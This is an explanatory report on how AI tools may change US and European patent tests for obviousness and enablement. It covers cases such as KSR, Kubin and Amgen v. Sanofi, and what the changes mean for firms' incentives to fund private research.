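# If AI Makes More Inventions Obvious: Patents, Secrecy and the Incentive to Fund Private Research

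## What patents require and why firms want them

A patent is a legal right to stop other people from making, using, selling or importing an invention for a limited time, usually twenty years from the application date. The invention must be new and not obvious to a competent worker in the field, and the application must describe it well enough for such a worker to make and use it. Artificial intelligence (AI) tools affect the last two requirements because they change what a competent worker can do. If more inventions fail these tests, firms lose one way to recover the money they spend on research, and some may fund less of it.

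Anyone who runs, finances or regulates private frontier research has to consider whether firms would fund less of it if AI makes more inventions obvious, and how much less. Private frontier research is research that firms pay for at the edge of what is known in any field, such as a drug company's search for a new class of antibiotics or an AI company's work on its next model. It excludes research by university and government laboratories, although firms often build on their results.

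### Why knowledge is hard to sell

The economic case for patents starts from a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow described in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Arrow treated invention as the production of information, which can cost a great deal to find but very little to pass on. If a firm works out a better production method and sells the details to one buyer, that buyer can reproduce them at almost no cost and resell them, so the firm's monopoly ends with its first sale. Even that first sale is hard to make, because the buyer cannot judge what the information is worth without seeing it, and has no need to pay after seeing it.

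The firm could instead keep the method inside its own factories. But other firms might make better use of it than its owner can, and using a method tends to reveal it, if only because employees change jobs. Legal rights help, though Arrow thought they could never fully solve the problem. His example is a metal found, after elaborate tests, to resist high heat. A patent might let its owner charge everyone who uses the metal for that reason. But a second inventor who reads the result and tests chemically related metals is also using the discovery, as is everyone who benefits from what that inventor finds, and no workable patent law could make them all pay.

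Economists use "appropriability" to mean the share of an invention's value that the firm funding it can keep. Arrow expected private firms to invest less in research than would be best for society, because they keep much less than the full value of their inventions, research is risky, and any number of people can use its results once they exist. He expected the shortfall to be worst in basic research, whose results are used mainly in other research.

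The same argument also implies that once someone has found a piece of information, its efficient price is only the cost of passing it on, since one more user takes nothing away from the others. Any higher price keeps some people from using it. So to the extent that property rights succeed in paying for invention, society underuses what the inventors found.

### The patent bargain and its price

Patents are a compromise between those two halves. The inventor publishes how the invention works, and in return the state grants an exclusive right to it for a fixed period. After that, anyone may use the invention. In the United States, the Constitution lets Congress secure such rights "for limited Times" to promote progress (Congressional Research Service, *Artificial Intelligence and Patent Law*, 2024).

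Suppose competing firms make a part for $10 and sell a million a year at that price. (The example follows Arrow, with numbers chosen only for illustration.) An inventor spends $15 million on a method that cuts the cost to $8. Without a patent, every firm copies the method, competition pushes the price down to $8, and the inventor never recovers the $15 million. With a patent, the inventor can charge the firms a royalty of up to $2 a part, since they would go back to the old method if it were any higher. At $2 a part, the royalties come to $2 million a year and cover the research cost in seven and a half years, ignoring interest.

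Buyers keep paying $10 until the patent expires and the price falls to $8. They then save $2 million a year on the parts they were already buying, and they also buy more, say 200,000 more a year. The patent was blocking those extra sales, and economists call the lost value deadweight loss. The buyers who were priced out valued the part at between $8 and $10, an average of about $1 more than the $8 price, so the loss on 200,000 parts is about $200,000 a year.

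A longer patent would pay for more expensive research, but it would also keep the price up for longer. The economist William Nordhaus modelled this trade-off in his 1969 book, *Invention, Growth, and Welfare*, to work out how long a patent should last. The best term is the one at which the value of the extra invention from adding another year equals the extra loss from a year of higher prices. The law professors Abramowicz and Duffy cite the model in *The Inducement Standard of Patentability* as an example of the usual starting point for economic analysis of patents.

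Nordhaus asked how long patents should last, but the same arithmetic applies to the obviousness test, which controls which inventions get a patent at all. If the $8 method had cost only $500,000 to find, a few months' head start over rivals might have covered that cost. The patent would then raise prices for years for an invention society would have had anyway. In 1966 the US Supreme Court similarly described the aim of the test as screening out inventions that would have appeared without "the inducement of a patent".

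Abramowicz and Duffy want courts to take that sentence as their guide, but concede that courts mostly quote it without applying it. The usual objection is that an examiner can compare an invention with earlier documents far more easily than she can work out what a firm would have done without patents. The sentence also leaves out time. Without patents, almost every invention would still be made eventually, though almost none immediately, so a patent often brings the invention forward. Abramowicz and Duffy therefore restate the trade as one in which the public gets innovation earlier and pays higher prices later, in years when the invention would have existed anyway.

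Bringing an invention to market also costs money. *AI-Generated Inventions* (de Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman, 2023) separates this development cost from the invention cost, which is the cost of finding the solution. Development includes design work, scaling up production and, for a drug, the trials that test whether it is safe and works. A firm that expects rivals to copy the finished product may refuse to pay the development cost even if the invention cost was nearly zero. The paper counts this as a separate reason for granting patents, alongside the familiar one of rewarding invention. Its third reason is that patents help firms transfer technology that the inventor might otherwise keep secret.

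### What an invention has to pass

The US obviousness test is in section 103 of the patent statute, *Conditions for patentability; non-obvious subject matter*. An invention cannot be patented if, given the prior art, the invention as a whole would have been obvious to "a person having ordinary skill in the art". The prior art is roughly everything public before the filing date. Patent lawyers call this hypothetical person the PHOSITA; this report uses "the skilled person". European law has a close counterpart, called inventive step, in Article 56 of the European Patent Convention.

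Two details of section 103 matter more now than they used to. First, a reform that took effect in 2013 moved the date for judging obviousness from the time of the invention to just before the filing date, as the Federal Register's *Updated Guidance for Making a Proper Determination of Obviousness* (2024) explains. A tool that became common in 2026 therefore does not make an invention filed in 2020 obvious. Second, how the inventor arrived at the invention does not count against the patent, whether it came from long toil or "a flash of genius", according to the official note to the section.

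Two U.S. Supreme Court cases explain how to apply the obviousness test. The first, *Graham v. John Deere Co. of Kansas City* (1966), partly concerned a shock absorber for ploughs in rocky soil. It requires a court or examiner to establish what the prior art contained, how the invention differs from it, and how skilled an ordinary worker in the field is. Outside evidence can then support either conclusion. If an industry had wanted a solution for years and others had tried and failed to find one, the solution was probably not obvious.

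Whether an invention counts as obvious depends heavily on the level of skill in its field. The higher the level, the more inventions look obvious, and AI affects the test through this level. The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Request for Comments Regarding the Impact of the Proliferation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists what courts consider in setting it, including the education of people working in the field, the sophistication of the technology and the speed at which innovations arrive.

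The second case, *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), was about an adjustable car pedal with an electronic sensor attached. Earlier patents already covered adjustable pedals and pedal-mounted sensors, so the dispute was over whether combining them was obvious. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears US patent cases, had required proof that something in the prior art taught, suggested or motivated the combination. The Supreme Court found this too rigid, because a skilled person has ordinary creativity and can often "fit the teachings of multiple patents together like pieces of a puzzle" (quoted in Abramowicz and Duffy). Some scholars concluded that the case had clearly raised the patentability bar, the size of the advance an invention needs to earn a patent. Judges moved the bar by describing the skilled person differently, without Congress changing the test, and they could do so again.

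After a patent is granted, rivals can still try to prove to the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, the patent office's own tribunal, that it covers something obvious. On 5 November 2026 the Federal Circuit upheld the board's finding that Google had failed to prove this about three patents on hand-held virtual reality viewers (Esfandiari 2026, *Federal Circuit Upholds PTAB Findings That Google Failed to Prove VR Viewer*). Eight days later the same court upheld the board's obviousness ruling against two patents on computer memory modules (Esfandiari 2026, *Federal Circuit Upholds PTAB Obviousness Ruling Against Memory Module Patents*). A firm deciding whether to fund research therefore cannot be sure of getting a patent or of keeping it.

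The other test is enablement. Under section 112 of the statute, the application must describe the invention in terms full and clear enough "to enable any person skilled in the art" to make and use it. That person may need some trial and error, but not undue experimentation. The public receives this disclosure in exchange for granting the patent, so an inventor who claims a whole family of chemical compounds but explains how to make only two may be claiming too much. Like obviousness, enablement depends on what the skilled person can do. If that person becomes more capable, more inventions become obvious, but a less detailed description may be enough to enable them.

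### Keeping rivals away without a patent

A firm that cannot get a patent, or does not want one, can keep its invention as a trade secret. In US law, a trade secret is information that has economic value because others do not generally know it, and that its holder takes reasonable measures to keep secret. The holder can sue someone who steals the secret or breaks a promise to keep it confidential, but cannot stop a rival from discovering it independently, and usually cannot stop one from working it out by buying the product and taking it apart. A trade secret has no expiry date and needs no examiner's approval, but it can lose its value at any time. Secrecy suits a factory process much better than a product that customers can inspect.

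Firms can also earn a return on an invention without any legal right over it. The simplest way is lead time, the period in which the first firm sells without imitators. A firm may also manufacture the product better than its imitators, using know-how that cannot be learned from documents, or produce on such a scale that a newcomer cannot match its costs. It may control something that a seller of the product needs, such as a distribution network, a repair service or a large stock of computing hardware. Medicines can also have regulatory exclusivity, a period in which the regulator will not approve a copy, whether or not the medicine is patented. Most firms use several of these protections at once, and the mix varies a great deal by industry, so losing patents could ruin one firm and barely affect another.

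### From AI tools to research budgets

The claim that AI will weaken private research by making inventions obvious is really a chain of claims, and each can fail separately.

1. AI tools make inventions easier to find in the field in question, and workers there actually use them.
2. The legal bar moves as a result: examiners and courts credit the skilled person with those tools, so that more applications fail.
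3. Losing the patent lowers appropriability. If lead time or scale was doing most of the work, it may hardly change.
4. Secrecy does not make up the difference.
5. The firm then cuts its spending on research, or moves it to projects that are easier to protect.

The last link is less automatic than it looks. Leaving aside interest and timing, a firm funds a project when

$$p \times s \times V > I + D$$

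where *V* is the total value of the invention, *s* the share that the firm can keep, *p* the chance of success, *I* the invention cost and *D* the development cost. A higher bar lowers *s*. The AI tools that caused it also lower *I*, and may raise *p*. Take the $15 million method again. If $12 million of that went on finding it, and AI cuts this part to $1 million, the firm needs to recover only $4 million, which is two years of the old royalty. If the $12 million went on testing and scaling up, AI can save at most the other $3 million, and the firm still needs six years.

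Patent counts are an unreliable measure of research. A firm that stops filing and keeps its methods secret will have fewer new patents even if its research has not changed, and a firm that uses AI to draft applications may file twice as many without hiring more researchers. Research spending and the number of projects started are better measures, though firms do not always publish them.

The law has not yet changed. Perritt (2026), in *Flash of Inspiration*, warns that generative AI could make every invention obvious if the skilled person's abilities come to include it, but the patent office has not adopted that rule. In its 2024 request for comments, the office asked the public how AI should affect the skilled person and said it was not announcing any new practice. Its November 2025 guidance covers a different matter, who counts as the inventor. The Congressional Research Service describes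 that guidance as treating AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and still requiring a human to conceive the invention.

USPTO officials said at a public briefing that the AI models under development for examiners assess obviousness from the perspective of a conventional skilled person who has no wide-ranging AI tool, according to Messinger's *USPTO PHOSITA Still Not a Person with an All-Knowing AI Tool*. The law firm Snell & Wilmer's *Inside the USPTO's AI Rollout* (2026) dates the briefing to 29 April 2026 and adds that the office is watching how AI changes the skilled person's capabilities and may issue further guidance.

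## How to tell whether AI has made an invention obvious

No patent statute makes an invention obvious merely because AI could have found it. An examiner refusing an application, or a rival attacking a granted patent, has to fit any argument about AI into the existing test for obviousness. They can try four arguments: that the skilled person would have used an AI tool, that an AI search would have led her to documents in a distant field, that AI predictions gave her good reason to expect success, or that an AI system had already published the answer.

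### Giving the skilled person AI

Examiners and judges already assume that the skilled person has the usual equipment of her field. *The Struggling Hypothetical* (Ni, 2026), a study of patents on drugs discovered with AI, cites *In re Kubin* (2009), in which the Federal Circuit considered a claim to a gene. Courts had long treated biotechnology as unpredictable, which helped applicants. But the court reasoned that the techniques for cloning and sequencing genes had become so well known and reliable that a skilled person would have expected to isolate this one. Expense doesn't make an invention nonobvious, since the same court has accepted that work can be routine even when it takes a lot of time and money.

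If AI screening becomes as ordinary in drug research as gene sequencing was by then, the same reasoning should apply to it. A challenger would need to show that the tool was public before the filing date, that ordinary workers in the field were using it, and that it would have led them to what the patent claims. Drug companies dispute that using AI is ordinary. In comments to the patent office in July 2024, which Ni reviews, Amgen argued that a person with AI has extraordinary skill, and the trade association PhRMA called AI drug discovery recent and highly experimental. Neither objection holds in a field where everyone uses the tools, because AI would no longer be experimental there, and using it would no more make a worker extraordinary than using a sequencing machine does.

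Secrecy is a more lasting obstacle. Drug companies keep their best models and training data confidential, and confidential material is not prior art, so the law can assume the skilled person has only public tools. Ni concludes that AI could make patents easier to get, contrary to the usual prediction. A molecule that a company found through a routine search with its private model may look surprising to a hypothetical chemist with a weaker public model. Whether AI raises or lowers the bar for patentability therefore depends partly on how far public tools lag behind private ones.

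Under section 103, the manner of making an invention cannot count against its patentability. A chemist who finds a molecule by hand and a firm that finds the same one with AI must therefore be judged the same way on obviousness. Treating whatever AI contributed as obvious would conflict with this rule, though trade groups for carmakers and computer firms proposed versions of that approach to the patent office in 2023, as the USPTO recounts in its 2024 request for comments. Proof that the inventor used AI is at most evidence of which tools were available. By the same logic, an inventor who never used AI can still lose the patent if ordinary colleagues would have used it and found the same thing.

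### Searching distant fields

Patent law assumes that the skilled person knows every public document in her field, though no actual worker does, as the law professors Dan Burk and Mark Lemley pointed out in 2002. This is some reason to doubt that AI search changes much, because a tool that finds every relevant paper only brings real researchers closer to the knowledge the law has always assumed. Villasenor (2024) takes roughly this view of AI as a search tool. Ni replies that this view ignores how much drug companies keep secret, since no search tool can find an unpublished document.

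AI search could still change which fields count in judging obviousness. Under US law, a document can support a finding of obviousness only if it is "analogous", meaning it comes from the inventor's own field or bears on the problem the inventor was trying to solve. If an engineer made a quieter fan by copying the fringe on an owl's wing, someone challenging the patent would have to show that a fan designer had reason to consult research on owls and to apply it to fans. An AI system can make that connection in seconds, and in 2024 the USPTO asked whether the analogous-art rule still makes sense given this ability.

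For now, challengers need evidence about how people in the field work. In a February 2025 case that Ni describes, a challenger wanted the skilled person to hold both an engineering degree and a medical degree. The Patent Trial and Appeal Board refused because the challenger gave no explanation or evidence for the combination. In heart monitoring, where mixed teams are common, the board accepted a skilled person who might belong to a team of engineers, computer scientists and cardiologists. Courts have given these questions little attention. Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen (2022) examined court judgments in *The Ghost in the Patent System* and found that judges discussed the skilled person in no more depth when an invention combined distant fields than when it combined close ones.

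Better search can also defeat applications without any change in the law, because examiners will find more of the documents that have always counted as prior art. In October 2025 the patent office began a pilot in which applicants can request an AI search of the prior art before examination (described in JD Supra's *5 in ’25*). But a search that uses the words of the finished application risks hindsight, because it will easily find the owl paper even though the fan designer would not have known to type "owl" before the invention.

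### Expecting the experiment to work

An idea can be worth trying without being obvious, because the challenger must also show a "reasonable expectation of success". The usual argument is that the skilled person had only a limited number of known options with predictable results, so trying them was routine. Predictive AI strengthens this argument by cutting a huge set of options down to a short list and improving the odds that something on the list will work. In a 2018 article that Ni cites, the patent attorneys Susan Tull and Paula Miller warned that this could make an invention obvious even when there were too many options for any human to work through.

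Besides a list of the tool's predictions, the challenger needs evidence from before the filing date that the tool was reliable on this kind of problem, such as a published test of how many of its suggestions worked. Without that evidence, the skilled person has a shorter list but no particular reason to trust it. Many models also give different answers to the same request, and the USPTO asked the public how to judge expected success in that case.

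The patent owner can answer with objective signs that the invention was hard, but AI changes what some of those signs mean. If rivals failed for ten years and then a new tool came out, their failures show how hard the problem was without it. If three of them then solve the problem within months of each other, the tool is probably the main reason they succeeded. Ni quotes a similar point from Lemley, that simultaneous invention can undercut a claim of long-felt need when a shock such as AI suddenly puts the answer within everyone's reach. But if rivals had the same tool and still failed, that should be very good evidence that the invention was not obvious.

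Surprising results can also help show that an invention was not obvious, especially when they reveal a new kind of benefit rather than more of the expected one. In one older case, a drug's unexpected lack of addictiveness supported its patent even though its effectiveness was no surprise. But this defence has become less reliable. In *Vanda v. Teva* (2023), the Federal Circuit found an invention obvious despite evidence of unexpected results, because the prior art gave good reason to expect success.

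### When AI has already published the answer

AI can also create prior art directly. A program can write and post millions of technical descriptions, and if one describes an invention before its inventor files, it may block the patent. An online project called All Prior Art attempted something like this. Kahwaji (2025), in *Safeguarding a Human-centric Patent System*, found no evidence that anyone had cited its output against an application.

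The challenger's main task is to prove that a document was publicly accessible, meaning that an interested person in the field could have found it before the filing date by searching with reasonable diligence. The Intellectual Property Owners Association's *IPO Comments on Impact of AI on Prior Art and PHOSITA* (2024) treat public accessibility as the key test. Sheer volume makes this harder to prove, since one useful paragraph among a hundred million useless ones may be too hard to find to count as public.

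Once the document counts as prior art, examiners presume that what it describes works, and the applicant has to show otherwise. According to Crouch (2024), courts first applied this presumption to inventions claimed in issued patents, because an examiner had checked them, then extended it to unclaimed material in those patents, and in 2012 to publications of every kind. It therefore covers the output of a text generator, even though nobody has checked it. Even if the applicant proves that the described device fails, the document still counts as prior art for whatever it teaches.

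*Generative AI and the Problem-Solution Approach*, by Gierse, Buchheim and colleagues, sets out the argument that text an AI system could have written but didn't is as irrelevant as an article that a human could have published but never did.

### One molecule, judged twice

In a hypothetical example, compound A weakly blocks an enzyme that contributes to a disease. A chemist can alter A at five positions and has 20 options for each, so there are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, variants. A company ranks all of them with an AI model, makes the top 50 and finds that one of them, compound B, is a hundred times as strong as A. It files for a patent in March 2026.

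The first standard is a skilled person without AI. She has a doctorate in chemistry, some years of experience in drug research and complete knowledge of the published work on A. If she can make and test 200 variants a year, the full set will take her 16,000 years. Since nothing in the literature points towards B either, the invention is not obvious by this standard.

Now suppose she has a screening model that anyone could download in 2024 and that most of her colleagues use. In published tests, about one in ten of its top-ranked compounds works. She ranks the 3.2 million variants over a weekend and orders the top 50, which include B, expecting about five to work. Every step was routine and she had good reason to expect a result, so a challenger has a strong case that B was obvious, even though the molecule, the literature and the statute are the same as before.

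The company would then look for facts that break this chain:

- Its own model may have learned from 30,000 unpublished lab results. If the public model ranks B at number 400,000, the skilled person never reaches it.
- B may turn out to spare the liver, which A and its relatives damage, when no public model predicted that. This is better evidence than B's extra strength, because it is a new kind of benefit.
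- Rivals may have screened variants of A with the same public model for two years and found nothing useful.
- Perhaps nobody knew that the enzyme mattered to the disease. Ni cites a 1969 ruling that finding the source of a problem can be patentable even if the remedy is then obvious.

The filing date also matters, because the second analysis would not apply if the company had filed in 2023, before the public model came out.

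### Why rerunning a model is a poor test

Giving a model the problem and seeing whether it proposes the invention is an unreliable test of obviousness if the model's training data run past the filing date. Most applications become public about 18 months after filing, and papers, product manuals and news stories follow, so the model may be repeating an answer from its training data. Perritt's *Flash of Inspiration* includes an evaluation by the AI model Claude of whether William Shockley's ideas for the transistor were obvious. Any recent model has been trained on decades of writing about transistors, so we cannot learn from its opinion what an engineer of the 1940s would have thought.

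Telling the model to ignore later knowledge probably won't fix this, since it doesn't work well on people. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 42% of mock jurors found an invention obvious in foresight, against 71% in hindsight. Instructing them on the Federal Circuit's older, stricter test made no significant difference.

An older model gives better evidence of what was obvious at the filing date. Mondaq's *AI Can Almost Generate Evidence of Patent Obviousness* states that both the model version and its training data must have been available before that date. Training data that predates the filing would exclude later disclosures of the invention, but the skilled person could not have used a model released after that date. Archives of old models make the test possible in principle. Gierse and colleagues count more than two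 million models on the public repository Hugging Face, and they suggest using Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, for applications filed after its release. Haque (2024) and two co-authors propose that the patent office keep dated copies of models for examiners to query.

Two problems remain even with an old model. Somebody has to write the question, and at the European Patent Office (EPO) examiners define the problem only after comparing the finished invention with the prior art. As Gierse and colleagues observe, the old model then faces a question that nobody could have asked at the time. The other problem is how many tries to allow. Suppose the model proposes the claimed solution in 2% of runs. One run will almost certainly miss it, but the chance that it turns up at least once in 100 runs is

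$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$$

A challenger who runs the model 100 times and submits the best answer has shown very little about whether the invention was obvious, because the skilled person would also have had to recognise that answer among the others.

A bolder argument is that a downloadable model is prior art. Internet and Technology Law considers whether a model whose parameters have not changed since before the filing date could, as prior art, demonstrate obviousness. The objection about unwritten articles also applies here, because having access to the model does not mean the public already had the answer.

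### Experiments with models as inventors and examiners

The most relevant experiment, in Stein's *Facially Apparent (but Non-Obvious as a Matter of Law)*, tested whether commercial chatbots already offered users the solution claimed in a patent. It used versions that predated each patent's priority date (usually its first filing date), so they could not have learned the solution from the patent itself. In the initial results, most professional programmers could already have obtained the patented solution from a chatbot for well over a third of recent software patents.

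That is a large share, but Stein cautions that it does not mean over a third of those patents are invalid. A chatbot needs a problem to solve, and spotting the problem may have been the inventor's main contribution. Stein thinks patents should not reward spotting a problem too readily, because some problems arise for everyone at once, and a patent on the evident solution then rewards whoever files first. The result also concerns software, where a chatbot can propose a complete solution in text. It is much weaker evidence about drugs, where somebody still has to make the compound and test it.

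Other researchers have used models to judge inventions rather than produce them. *Evaluating Generative Patent Language Models* (2022) suggested that an invention might be obvious if a model trained on patents assigns a high probability to the text of its claim. The paper leaves open whether probable text means an obvious invention. Often it won't, because a surprising machine can be described in stock phrases. Perritt instead had Claude apply the ordinary legal test for obviousness, and rates its analysis as close to an examiner's.

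Human examiners are not a very consistent benchmark. Lemley and Sampat (2012) found that important decisions depend heavily on which examiner gets the application. Oppenheimer (2025) proposes AI tools as a check on examiners' hindsight bias and reports an experiment on whether this is feasible. A model could well make decisions more consistent, but someone would still have to specify which tools the skilled person has, and AI has made that unclear.

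### Who should the skilled person be?

The law professor Ryan Abbott gives the most radical answer. In *Everything Is Obvious*, he argues that once inventive machines become standard in a field, the skilled person should be a person using such a machine, or simply the machine. An invention would then be obvious if the standard machine could reproduce it. As machines improved, more inventions would become obvious, until everything was obvious and patents as we know them ended. Abbott does not regard this as a disaster, because society may not need patents to get inventions if common machines can easily reproduce every one.

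Written Description's *We Robot Comments on Ryan Abbott's Everything is Obvious* (2018) raises several good objections to Abbott's machine standard. The machine's answer depends on how a human words the problem, so the test is less objective than it looks. Few cases seem to turn on exactly how skilled the skilled person is, so replacing that person with a machine may change fewer outcomes than Abbott expects. However, that observation comes from an era of small differences in skill, and a very large jump might matter more. The post also notes that many promising drug candidates are already obvious in the sense that chemists can easily think of them. Companies need patents on them because clinical trials are expensive, and a machine standard would not make the trials cheaper.

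Perritt has argued both for and against the view that AI makes everything obvious. *Creative Destruction for the Patent System* (Perritt, 2026) describes a scenario in which AI both generates inventions and stands in for the skilled person, so everything gets invented and nothing deserves a patent. Even then, Perritt doubts that the patent system will collapse, because economic interests and resistance to change will slow its decline. *Flash of Inspiration* argues that inventions should stay patentable if they come from sudden insights like Nikola Tesla's, which Perritt believes AI cannot have. He contrasts these insights with Thomas Edison's method of testing one option after another, which AI can imitate.

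This fits badly with section 103, which treats inventions the same whether they came from long work or a flash of genius. If Perritt replied that insight is only a sign that nobody could have predicted the result, a court could ask about predictability directly, without considering insight. His distinction also depends on a permanent limit to what AI can do, which a firm planning ten years of research would be unwise to count on.

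Ni sorts the proposals that bear on drug discovery into three families. Status quo proposals keep the present test on the assumption that it will adapt. But it is hard to establish how good the "average" model in a field is when companies hide their models and the same model gives different answers on different days. Reformist proposals redefine the skilled person, for example as a team, a machine, or someone with the best AI available. The last of these avoids the search for an average, but the US legal standard is ordinary skill, and courts would have to work out years later which model had been best on a given date. Replacement proposals use other evidence, such as long-felt need, unexpected results, or the specialised data behind a model. Ni objects that AI weakens the first two as evidence, and that the quality of the data reveals little about the invention itself. Ni would eventually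 replace non-obviousness for AI-discovered drugs with a test that also considers commercial viability.

Kahwaji would still judge obviousness from the viewpoint of a skilled human, but one who has whatever AI tools have become common in the field. Kahwaji also wants applicants to disclose their use of AI, because an examiner who doesn't know about it may mistake routine output for ingenuity. If fewer inventions qualify for patents as a result, Kahwaji thinks the public may benefit from having fewer trivial patents. Romm (2021), in *Putting the Person in PHOSITA*, agrees that AI should count like any other tool once people in a field widely use it, but argues against mandatory disclosure because it could confuse the analysis and hold AI-assisted inventions to a higher standard than identical ones made without AI.

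Treating AI as another tool seems closest to existing law, since the Federal Circuit did roughly the same with gene sequencing. This approach won't give precise answers about the average model, but courts have never measured ordinary skill precisely either. They decide cases using evidence about what people in a field actually do.

### The law in late 2026

The US patent office has asked the right questions but hasn't answered them. In 2024 it requested comments on whether the skilled person is a human or a machine, which AI tools to presume that person uses, how to treat models with later training data, and whether AI-written disclosures should count as prior art. It held a public listening session that July (USPTO's *Impact of the Proliferation of AI on Prior Art and PHOSITA* (2024)). As of April 2026, the office's list of its AI notices included nothing later on either the skilled person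 or prior art (USPTO).

The closest US ruling is *AliveCor v. Apple* (2025), in which the Federal Circuit upheld a decision against patents on heart monitoring. Ni reads it as endorsing the view that a skilled person has access to machine learning and can adapt known algorithms to new kinds of data. That may read too much into the case. The earlier documents in the dispute already described machine learning, so the court only had to decide how far a skilled person would extend what they described, not whether she would ask an AI system to come up with the invention. A drug company could cite the case on the first question, but it would need a new argument on the second.

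The European Patent Office (EPO) asks whether the skilled person *would* have arrived at the invention, not just whether she could have. Its Boards of Appeal have so far given chatbots little weight, and in decisions T 1193/23 and T 206/22 they declined to treat chatbot answers as evidence of what a skilled person would understand. According to the law firm Maddocks, the boards reasoned that users don't know what data the model learned from, and that its answers depend on the context and exact wording of the question. The boards also objected that the answers were not tied to knowledge at the priority date. An archived model would meet that last objection, as Gierse and colleagues point out, but not the one about wording. They say the prevailing view in autumn 2025 was that the EPO's skilled person does not yet routinely use generative AI.

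Change at the EPO may take a while. The office normally needs more than one article or patent to treat something as common general knowledge, so, on Kahwaji's reading, AI methods must become widespread in a field before the skilled person is assumed to have them. The Unified Patent Court, which hears patent cases for many EU countries, offers little guidance on AI. In April 2025 its Munich division used the EPO's approach to inventive step and remarked that the German alternative should usually give the same result.

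Meanwhile, US patents may be getting easier to keep. The patent office proposed a rule to restrict inter partes review, its procedure for challenging granted patents. Unified Patents, which opposes the rule, reports in *NPRM News and Views* that Ford, Toyota, Tesla and other large manufacturers objected to it. If the office hears fewer challenges, more weak patents will survive, regardless of what tools the skilled person has.

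It is hard to tell from the allowance rate, the share of decided applications that become patents, whether AI has raised the bar for a patent. The office's published policy doesn't instruct examiners to refuse more applications because of AI, and Stein's results suggest that many patents are still granted for solutions a chatbot could have supplied. The rate also varies for other reasons. Lemley and Sampat found that the US office had granted patents on 525 of 869 applications whose European counterparts had failed, or 60%, so the outcome already depends a good deal on which office decides. And if firms use AI to file large numbers of weak applications, the rate could fall even if the bar stays the same. A better sign would be examiners citing AI tools as part of ordinary skill when they refuse applications, and the board and the Federal Circuit upholding those refusals.

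## How to tell whether an AI-assisted invention is properly disclosed

An invention can be far from obvious and still lose its patent because the application teaches too little. The usual dispute is over how much trial and error it leaves to the reader. US examiners and courts decide this with the Wands factors, which the Federal Circuit set out in *In re Wands* (1988). The USPTO's *The Enablement Requirement*, a chapter of its manual for examiners, lists eight:

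- how broad the claims are
- the nature of the invention
- the state of the prior art
- the level of ordinary skill in the field
- how predictable the field is
- how much direction the inventor gives
- whether the application contains working examples
- how much experimentation a reader would still have to do

Examiners can't refuse an application on one of these factors while ignoring the rest. In *Wands*, the patent office had refused claims to a hepatitis B test that used monoclonal antibodies, because readers would need to make and screen their own antibodies. The court reversed because the methods were well known and the applicant had run the whole procedure three times, getting at least one suitable antibody each time.

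An application can leave the reader a lot of routine work as long as it points her in the right direction. In another case from 1988, about a medical device with electrodes, the Federal Circuit did not think that studies costing about $50,000 and lasting six to twelve months were enough to show undue experimentation.

### Twenty-six antibodies and a class of millions

The leading case on broad claims is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Amgen Inc. v. Sanofi* (2023). Amgen and Sanofi each sold an antibody that lowers cholesterol by blocking a protein called PCSK9, and each had a patent on its own antibody, identified by its sequence of amino acids. The case concerned only two later patents, in which Amgen claimed every antibody that binds to a particular region of PCSK9 and blocks the protein.

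Amgen had given the sequences of 26 such antibodies, but the class potentially contained millions. Amgen offered two methods for finding the others. The first, called a roadmap, was to generate a range of antibodies and test which ones bind to the right spot and block the protein. The second was to swap some amino acids in a working antibody for similar ones and test whether it still works. The Court called these methods "little more than two research assignments" and unanimously found the claims invalid.

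JD Supra quotes the Court's comparison with a combination lock that has 100 tumblers, each with 20 positions, which gives about 10¹³⁰ possible combinations. Someone who has found 26 combinations that open the lock can't claim all the other working ones by telling people to keep trying.

The Court left inventors a way to claim a whole class from a few examples, by identifying "some general quality" that makes its members suitable for the purpose. It took this from an 1895 case about light bulbs. Two inventors had made a filament from carbonized paper and claimed all fibrous and textile materials, and Thomas Edison then used bamboo. The two inventors' claim might have survived if they had found a quality common to those materials that made them suitable for lamps.

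The *Amgen* ruling applies beyond antibodies. The USPTO's *Guidelines for Assessing Enablement in Utility Applications and Patents* (2024) tell examiners to keep using the Wands factors in every technology, though they don't mention AI. They describe a later case about a botulinum toxin treatment, where the claim covered any response rate from 50% to 100% but a skilled reader could not have got above 62% without undue experimentation. Courts have since used *Amgen* to strike down similar antibody claims, according to *The Future of Genus Patenting Strategies for Antibodies Post-Amgen* (Silbersher, 2026). On 9 July 2026 the Federal Circuit also upheld a ruling against Wyeth's claims to methods of treating cancer, because gaps in the application left readers too much experimentation (McDermott, 2026, *CAFC Affirms Lack of Enablement Ruling Due to Gaps in Specification*).

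### Filing on predictions

A model can propose 10,000 candidates in less time than a chemist needs to make one, which tempts firms to claim far more than they have tested. US law doesn't forbid this. An applicant need not have built the invention before filing, and the application may include "prophetic" examples, which describe predicted results. AI predictions seem to qualify under current law, but the applicant must not present them as completed experiments. The USPTO wants prophetic examples written in the present or future tense, and two of the cases it cites involved inventors who had used the past tense for experiments they never ran.

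The examiner also must give reasons for doubting what an application teaches before refusing it. So a firm with plausible predictions may well get its broad claim. It may learn how weak the claim is only years later, when a rival with money at stake makes a few hundred of the compounds and reports that most fail.

How much a prediction supports a claim should depend on how reliable the model is for that kind of problem. The manual treats animal and laboratory tests similarly. They count as working examples of a treatment if people in the field accept that the results correlate reasonably well, even if not exactly, with what happens in patients. By analogy, an applicant relying on a model should report how many of its suggestions the firm made and how many of those worked. This is an inference from the existing rules, and a court might require more evidence for a model's predictions than for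 animal or laboratory tests.

If nobody can explain why an AI model proposed a particular compound, I don't think that makes the compound much harder to disclose, since section 112 requires an explanation of how to make and use the invention, not why it works. A formula, a synthesis and a known use will usually be enough. Opacity becomes a real problem when the claim covers a class, because the reader must be able to recognise the "general quality" its members share. A reader who doesn't have the model can't tell which compounds meet a criterion like "scores above 0.9 on our private model".

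Older rules suggest a remedy. If a method needs an apparatus that readers can't easily get, the application must disclose the apparatus too. If an invention uses a newly found microorganism that words can't adequately describe, the inventor can deposit a sample in a public collection. The obvious counterpart for AI would be to deposit the model's weights, but that would give away the asset that many drug companies most want to keep secret.

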